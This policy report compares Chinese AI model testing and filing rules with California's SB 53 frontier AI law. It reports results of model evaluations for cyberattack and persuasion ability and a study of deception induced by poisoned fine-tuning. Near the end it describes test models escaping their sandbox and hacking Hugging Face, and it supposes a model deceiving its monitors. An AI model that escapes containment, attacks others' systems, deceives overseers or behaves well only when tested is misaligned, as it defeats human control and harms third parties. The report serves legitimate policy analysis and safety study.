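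In July 2025, the laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone.

### The 2026 results

The newest version of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is from February 2026 and lists 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, all available by the end of January. It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks, and collusion. The lack of an update on biological and chemical risks is a notable gap because help with weapons of mass destruction is one of the main dangers that the US state laws address.

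To test cyberattacks, the researchers gave each model hacking tools and 32 simulated targets. Seventeen were single computers with a known security hole. Seven were groups of computers, most of which also included safe machines, so the model had to find the weak ones. Five were chains, in which the model had to break into one computer and use it to reach another, and three had a firewall. Each model had up to five attempts at each target. The final score runs from 0 to 1. The groups and chains count for 30% each, and the single computers and firewalls for 20% each.

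The persuasion tests used another AI model as the target. The tested model tried to reverse the target's opinion in one test and change the target's vote in the other.

| Model | Developer | Cyberattack score | Opinion shifted | Vote manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
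| Doubao-seed-1-8 | ByteDance | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% |

No model completed the longest attack, which ran through two connected networks. Claude and Gemini broke into the first computer but could not move on to the next. Models also did worse when the researchers mixed safe computers with vulnerable ones, so success against a single target is a poor guide to how a model would do in a real network.

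Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table shows one success in three for each of Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax. If the text is right, the three models' scores should each be about 0.07 lower. Claude and GPT-5.2 would still lead, but MiniMax's score would fall by about half. An error of this size could matter a great deal if a regulator ever used such scores to decide which models may be sold.

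The high persuasion rates are weak evidence about people, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards models for pleasing users. The laboratory's earlier experiments with human participants, which covered nine controversial topics, found that more capable models were generally more persuasive.

The deception experiments may be the most useful for policy. Liu and colleagues took four models with public weights and trained them further on ordinary instructions mixed with some wrong medical advice. Even when bad examples made up 1% of the data, the models stated things they had earlier treated as false much more often. The rate of such dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one Qwen model and 24 in Seed-OSS. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so a good test result before release may not hold for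 the versions people later use.

The 2026 report scores models on cyberattacks, persuasion and deception without placing them in the green, yellow or red zone, so it is hard to tell whether a cyberattack score of 0.335 is comfortably safe or close to the yellow line. The results also soon became outdated. By August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices on Concordia's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

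### Whether a test can stop a release

No company needs a pass from either city's institute before it releases a model. Under Article 16 of Shanghai's 2022 law, the city "encourages" companies or outside bodies to test the companies' models, according to the text from the Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress. If a model affects the public interest, the city also encourages the company to submit the evaluation to the department in charge of industry. The article requires neither step, but national rules require public generative AI services to go through tests as part of filing.

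Most of the national guidance on severe risks is voluntary too. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, but also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The framework is not binding, but regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

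Voluntary testing has produced few public results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, but customers and outside researchers could not check them, and city officials could only if the companies shared the results.

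There is no clear public case of a city-backed test stopping or changing a release. In the Shanghai tests, Liu and colleagues chose models that were already available, so the results came too late to stop those versions but could still affect later ones. Some Chinese companies became more cautious in 2026. Concordia AI reported in September and October that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted what its Kimi models would do in cyberattacks. Both companies are based in Beijing, but no public evidence links either decision to a test by a city-backed centre.

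Zeng Yi, the dean of the Beijing institute, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The report assesses 24 countries and finds most of them weaker at technical testing and verification than at setting up institutions. China's cities fit that pattern, since they have testing centres but have not made their tests a condition of release.

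### Serving industry and safety together

There are good reasons to put safety testing inside a laboratory that also serves industry. Tests for severe risks need expensive computers and people who know how to train large models, and a laboratory that already builds models has both. To study deception, the Shanghai researchers retrained a model with 235 billion weights, which a small watchdog would struggle to do.

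Such a laboratory can also produce fixes. Liu and colleagues set one AI agent to attack a website's code and another to repair it. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90% of the security holes without breaking the site. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60% of the repairs disabled part of the service. In another experiment, extra training made a small model's opinions shift about 60% less under persuasion. Companies can use these methods directly, which gives them a reason to work with the testers.

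Testing may also help exports. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a national standards group on AI safety. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting he called for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. Mutual recognition could spare Chinese companies from repeating tests abroad, but foreign regulators would presumably agree to it only if they trusted the Chinese tests. In that case, the pursuit of exports would raise testing standards.

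The main objection is that a city-funded tester may hesitate to fail a local company. City News Service (2026) reported that Shanghai plans to spend an extra 1 billion yuan a year for five years on helping AI companies, and has a 22.5-billion-yuan AI investment fund. If the fund holds shares in a company, a damaging test result would cost the city money. The head of the Commission of Economy and Informatization announced the extra spending, and companies are encouraged to send their evaluations to the same commission.

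The laboratory also has interests of its own, because it competes with some of the developers it tests and its director helps to write the national standards. Its list of 13 models includes neither its own Intern models nor any from SenseTime, the reported founding partner. It may have left them out for an innocent reason, such as preferring the most widely used models, but readers cannot compare the laboratory's own products with the rest.

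There is some evidence against the objection. The laboratory published the scores of MiniMax, a Shanghai company, with the others, including a 95.3% success rate at shifting another model's opinion. It also reported that a model from ByteDance, a major Chinese developer, was the best of the ten at manipulating votes. But publishing a score is much easier than failing a product. No sale depended on these results, so the laboratory has not yet had to choose between a safety finding and a local company's launch.

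Private testers face a similar problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model in 2026. Under the terms listed in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI also works with developers in other ways. For example, its staff co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with staff from Z.AI.

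City-backed centres could adopt similar terms and publish them. They could also make their work easier for outsiders to repeat. Some of the Shanghai laboratory's simulated targets come from a public collection of security holes, so another team could rerun part of the cyberattack test and check whether any model got past a firewall. But repeating the tests would not establish how dangerous a given score is. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the measurement of AI safety as a relatively immature science, in China and elsewhere, and even a fully independent tester would have to decide which scores count as dangerous.

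## How Chinese local regulators register and penalise AI services

China's local cyberspace offices can stop a company from releasing a chatbot, which its city-backed laboratories cannot do. These offices are the provincial and municipal branches of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. They apply a national rule, so companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen have the same legal duties, though cities differ in how much help and money they offer.

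In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's first regulation specifically on generative AI (Luo and Dan, 2023, *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*). The measures require filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that this generally covers all generative AI open to the public, including ordinary chatbots and image generators.

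### From application to launch

Regulators review only finished models, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. For example, a Shanghai start-up that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a travel adviser can't apply with a prototype.

The company first assesses itself. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to do this (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The standard is formally only recommended, but its introduction states that it supports filing, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

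The start-up has to sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a broad official category. It also writes its own exam for the model. The exam needs at least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky answers, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not refuse. The company must update these questions at least once a month. It then runs the following checks:

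| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risky questions, judged by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
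| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, so a general chatbot cannot avoid politics. A specialised service such as the travel adviser may leave out subjects it doesn't deal with, but the company must then add them to the list of things the model refuses to discuss.

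The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes words or blocks replies, so users should see fewer bad answers than the testers do. It still seems low for a safety test, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. A more serious weakness is that one pass mark covers all 31 kinds of risk in the standard. The standard requires only 20 privacy questions in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten. The model could get all ten wrong and lose one percentage point.

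The start-up next applies through Shanghai's cyberspace office, which reviews the application before the CAC completes the filing. According to ChinaTalk, the authorities test the model directly, in several rounds. The filing is close to a licence, because the regulator tests the product repeatedly and can withhold its filing number. The start-up must also complete an older procedure for registering algorithms (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026), which ChinaTalk describes as largely a formality.

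ChinaTalk found that review of a newly developed model usually takes two to five months. The CAC then lists the service in a public notice. Once the chatbot is running, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

The company must also reassess the model after each important update. CSET considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies revise their models. The public register also gives some reason for doubt. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records a change to only one service's filing information in September and October 2026. More than 1,200 services were on the list by then, and companies must have updated many of them in that time. Regulators may review updates privately,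 but the public can't tell from the list whether the version now running is the one officials tested.

### The shorter route for services built on a filed model

The start-up could avoid most of this by building its travel adviser on another company's filed model. A service that directly calls such a model only needs to register with the local cyberspace office. The office issues an "online launch number" instead of a filing number, as AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* explains. If the start-up retrained the model first, it would probably need a full filing, because regulators would not have reviewed the retrained model.

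Registration is growing faster than filing. At the end of 2025, China had 748 filed services and 435 registered ones, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones, an increase of 497 filings and 520 registrations in ten months. Local offices therefore decide alone on a growing share of the services people use.

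This division of work sensibly avoids repeating 2,000 questions for every small app that runs on the same model, but an app's risks also depend on its instructions, the tools it can use and who its users are. A filed model that gives harmless travel advice could do more damage as a companion for lonely teenagers. National regulators have begun to treat such companions separately. Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and one service of this kind completed a full filing in September or October.

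### Filing totals by province

Local cyberspace offices announce their totals on social media, and business news sites republish them. Guangdong had 266 filed services by November 24, 2026, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Shanghai had 213 by November 11, according to Cailianshe's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Beijing's newest exact total is 216 at the end of February, from GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing ranked first in the country then and may still.

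The order is different for registrations. Beijing had 352 by November 19, after adding 106 in a single batch, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Yicai's *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 278 in Shanghai a week later. Guangdong had 64 in July, the latest figure available, according to Jiemian's *广东省新增11款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). It is unclear why Guangdong had so many filed models but so few registered apps. Companies there may build more of their own models, or the local office may have been slower to process registrations.

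No comparable recent total is readily available for Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba.

### What the tests cover

The 31 kinds of risk in the national standard fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
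- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation, and physical or mental health;
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

Each kind of risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for each of the others, and the refusal tests must cover only these two groups. Political control is a large part of the exam, but a chatbot can also lose marks for insulting disabled people or revealing someone's home address.

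None of the standard's 31 categories explicitly mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though some severe misuse would fall under broader categories. Instructions for a bomb, for example, could count as promoting terrorism or violence, or as endangering someone's health. A careful company might include questions about such misuse, but the standard's list doesn't require it to, and 50 questions on terrorism could all be about propaganda.

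The standard's computer security rules require companies to look for hidden backdoors in a model, audit the code they use to build it, and watch for users who try to manipulate it or steal data. If a model serves critical infrastructure or automatic control systems, the company must have protective measures suited to the risk. These rules mostly protect the AI system from attackers and don't require companies to measure how well it could attack someone else.

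The tests are also limited by their format, in which testers ask a question and judge the answer. This catches hate speech or a leaked phone number, but works badly for an AI agent that breaks into a network over several hours or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments on cyberattacks and deception come closer to testing for these dangers, but a company can complete filing without them. A model could therefore meet every pass mark in the standard and still have some of the abilities that the US state laws focus on most.

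The organisations that drafted the testing standard include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the police ministry, according to CSET's translation. Companies often help write technical standards, and they know which tests are practical, but they have little reason to propose a test that could keep their best models off the market.

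### Campaigns and penalties

Cyberspace offices enforce the rules largely through campaigns that each target one type of violation for a few weeks or months. In April 2025 the CAC ordered a campaign against the misuse of AI. By November, Shanghai's office had told local app stores to take down 54 noncompliant apps and had penalised three websites that refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). It is unclear what each service had done wrong, how large the penalties were or how many services the office checked, so the 54 removals can't be used to estimate how common violations were.

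The websites' refusal probably mattered legally. Under Article 21 of the 2023 measures, regulators first apply the penalties in other national laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If none of these fits, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses. Like the promotion laws of Shenzhen and Shanghai, the measures set no fine of their own, but the cyberspace offices have a clearer power to stop a service and have used app stores to remove services quickly.

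National lawmakers have since amended one of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law. The amended version took effect on January 1, 2026, and has a new clause on AI safety and development, according to an October 2025 newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The newsletter also listed Beijing's first case against a false advertisement made with AI, which shows that officials can punish some misuse under older rules unrelated to filing.

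The campaigns grew in 2026. China Daily (2026) reported that in April the CAC announced penalties over the labelling of AI-generated content, some of them against the individuals responsible. Rules from 2025 require such content to carry a visible label and hidden data that lets officials trace it. Merits & Tree's July newsletter reported that in the first phase of another national campaign, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 noncompliant AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. Shanghai's work with 17 large platforms in May and June took place during the same campaign.

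The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services that had completed filing or registration by October. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since a "product" could be a small agent or a face-swapping tool inside a larger app. Still, many AI products evidently reach users without properly going through the filing system, and officials find them later or not at all.

These campaigns are evidence against the simple view that supporting the AI industry crowds out enforcement. Shanghai spends heavily on its AI industry, yet its cyberspace office still removed apps and punished websites. One reason may be that the office belongs to a national regulator's network rather than to the city's industrial department. But the known violations concern content, labels and paperwork. It is also unclear whether any of the 54 apps came from a major Shanghai developer, and a city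 loses much less by removing an obscure app than by suspending its leading chatbot.

### Advice and cash for filing

Local governments also help companies through the filing process. Beijing's cyberspace office offers applicants one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press. Shanghai has a walk-in centre at Mosu Space.

Some local governments tie subsidies to the national filing of AI models. Under a policy from December 2025, the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gives a company 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) when it first completes a national filing for a generative AI model. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone in the capital, subsidises customers instead. Its "model vouchers" cover up to half the cost of using an AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. The zone has budgeted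 100 million yuan a year for the vouchers. The model must have completed national filing, and the applicant must have had no major administrative penalty in the past three years.

This money may well improve compliance. A small company may not know which rules apply to it, and the reward could pay for testers and better data. The CAC makes the final decision on filings, so Chongqing can't pass its own companies. The reward also covers only a company's first filing, so it doesn't encourage companies to file many nearly identical models. Beijing's vouchers may work even better because they bring customers to filed models, and a developer that skipped filing would lose those sales.

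Cities also appear to treat filings as a measure of industrial success. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasts of 1.4 billion registered users and puts the city's share of all filed and registered services at 35%. The CAC's totals for the end of 2025 give a share of about 30%, so the city may have used an older national figure. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission similarly lists 137 filed models among the city's AI achievements, next to new computing centres and innovation districts.

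A city that wants a high count has a reason to make filing easy. Beijing's cyberspace office both coaches applicants and reviews their applications, which puts it in an awkward position. The waiting time may have shortened because companies now submit better applications, or because officials check them less closely. Private firms also sell coaching, and Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, compares them to test-prep services. Coaching can make a chatbot safer in the ways the exam measures, but it can also teach the chatbot to handle familiar questions and little else, especially as the company writes the first set of questions itself. The authorities' own tests are a useful check on this if they use different questions.

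The number of filings doesn't show which effect is stronger. Filings rose quickly in 2026, but so did the number of AI products and the pressure from enforcement campaigns, and Chongqing's reward was new. Rejection rates would be better evidence. If they stayed steady while waiting times fell, the guidance would probably be working as intended, but the CAC's notices list only the services that passed. Regulators could also use records they already hold to compare how often filed services later break the rules in cities with and without rewards.

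## California's frontier AI law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but developers decide for themselves when to release a model. California has no power comparable to that of China's internet regulator, which can keep a chatbot off the market by withholding a filing number. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill a year before he signed SB 53, and in late 2026 his administration proposed bringing back parts of the vetoed bill.

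### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to run safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down promptly, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. It would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, chosen by the governor and legislature, would have overseen the work, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

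Wiener argued that governments tend to wait for a technology to hurt people before they act. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, saying it would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's place as the global hub for innovation (CalChamber, 2024). According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move on a state bill.

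Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, so a large model would face strict standards even when it did something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

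Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

His first two objections apply almost equally well to the law he later signed. SB 53 also covers only models above a computing threshold, and it takes no more account of where people use them. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, which suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to the veto than his message implied. His objection about evidence fits his later decision better, since a disclosure law can produce the evidence he said was missing.

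Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the veto of SB 1047 a lost opportunity to set guardrails. The group had co-sponsored the bill and later sponsored SB 53 with two other advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

### From the California Report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state find another approach, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared the following June. It draws on empirical research, historical cases and simulations, and recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would rely on companies' technical knowledge while finding ways to check what they say.

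The report was meant to support California's AI industry as well as safety. Newsom thanked the experts for helping the state "nurture AI technology" while keeping residents' safety in mind (Governor of California, 2025).

In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing, into a disclosure law for the largest developers. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new provisions as an application of the California Report. The bill had already dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its new regulator and its duties on computing suppliers. Lawmakers made further changes before the final votes in September, as analyses by the California State Assembly and the California Legislature record:

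| Subject | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None required |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
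| City and county rules on the same risks | Allowed | Overridden if adopted since the start of 2025 |
| Casualties that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Only the last change made the bill stricter. Losing the audits probably mattered most, because the state would have used them to check whether companies kept their promises. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that enforcement now relied more on "trust" than "verify", with whistleblowers and incident reports left to reveal any problems. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

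In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. In its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked California to let developers satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. The final law allows this only for incident reporting, where the state may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

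The supporters of SB 53 gave a different reason for its limits. The legislature's findings say the state should track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. That explains a high revenue threshold, but not a lower maximum penalty for companies that earn more than $500 million.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

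### What a developer must do

SB 53 applies to a company from the start of a training run if the company intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so some duties begin before the model is finished. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers.

A large developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework. The California Legislature lists ten subjects for it to address, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also deal with risks inside the company, such as a model getting around the systems that monitor it.

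The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these. For example, it doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or which safeguards a developer needs once a model can give that help. The law leaves those choices to the developer, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing is much harder to sue than one that promises to do it.

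The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change up to 30 days later.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card, a document that many companies already publish with a model.

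Some risks arise before release, when a company's own staff or AI agents use a new model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. Each developer's framework determines when it makes the assessments.

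Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following the framework. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

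#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

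SB 53 also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, nor is an engineer who works on something else and notices a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

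Older state law reduces this problem because it already protects employees in general who report suspected violations of law to the authorities. The gap matters most when something is dangerous but legal. Under SB 53, a safety researcher can take such a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list leaves out journalists and, more oddly, the state office that receives incident reports.

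Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting safety concerns. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees.

#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). The penalty section names only large frontier developers, which each have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty alone would rarely make it worthwhile to delay a profitable model, though a company that violates several duties could owe more, and the publicity of a lawsuit might hurt more than the fine.

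### Two developers above the threshold

Suppose two independent companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Last year one earned $300 million and the other $600 million.

| Duty or consequence | $300 million company | $600 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
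| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face the act's civil penalties | No | Yes |

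Suppose each company discovers on June 1 that its model has deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both must report this by June 16. If neither does, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the larger company but nothing from the smaller one under the penalty section, even if the smaller company's model is more dangerous.

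The smaller company can cross the revenue threshold without changing its model. If a parent company with $250 million in other revenue buys it, their combined revenue of $550 million will put it above the threshold once that revenue counts for the previous calendar year. If its own sales double this year, it will have the full duties next year.

### The first year

SB 53 requires developers to post frameworks on their own websites but does not create a public register, so there is no official list of the companies that consider themselves covered. Anyone checking compliance has to visit each developer's site. Anthropic, for example, published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

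A published framework is only weak evidence that the law has changed anything, because the legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing such documents voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It would be more useful to know whether the frameworks became more specific in 2026, and whether companies followed them when a launch was at stake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, treats how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California still has to make.

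The state has set up a secure portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence. Developers also use it to submit their summaries of internal risks.

There is no public count of the reports California has received under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. By January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised reports and the attorney general must begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A low number of incident reports would be hard to interpret because the law defines an incident so narrowly.

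### Hacks that the law did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these events triggered SB 53, and OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face hack. Pho reported that California officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

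Under the statute's definitions, an incident without injuries or damage on a huge scale can only fall into the deception category. A model may break out of a test environment by exploiting a software flaw, without deceiving its developer. Even if it does use deception, the developer must report it only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model able to escape and attack another company arguably meets that test, but the state did not read the law that way.

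European law applied more broadly to the same event. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future incidents may not be.

Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented the hack. Outside auditors might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but a shutdown switch would have helped only if someone noticed the escape in time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before they reached Hugging Face.

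OpenAI asked California for more regulation a year after its letter about the dangers of patchwork regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connected the request to the company's security failures. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These changes would cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack, but a model's escape might still go unreported if it exposed nobody's confidential data.

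In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging that the company lacked adequate safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### The argument over "trust but verify"

The Carnegie report, by Ziosi and colleagues, gives the most developed defence of SB 53's approach. Lawmakers who act before they understand a fast-changing technology may lock in rules that don't work, but people may get hurt while they wait for better evidence. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a disclosure law helps with both problems because it makes companies produce the evidence that later rules will need. The companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices and then checks their claims.

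AEI reaches a similar conclusion, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good argument against writing precise technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against audits, which don't require lawmakers to know in advance what good safety practice looks like. An auditor can check a company against the company's own framework, and the earlier draft of SB 53 would have required such audits.

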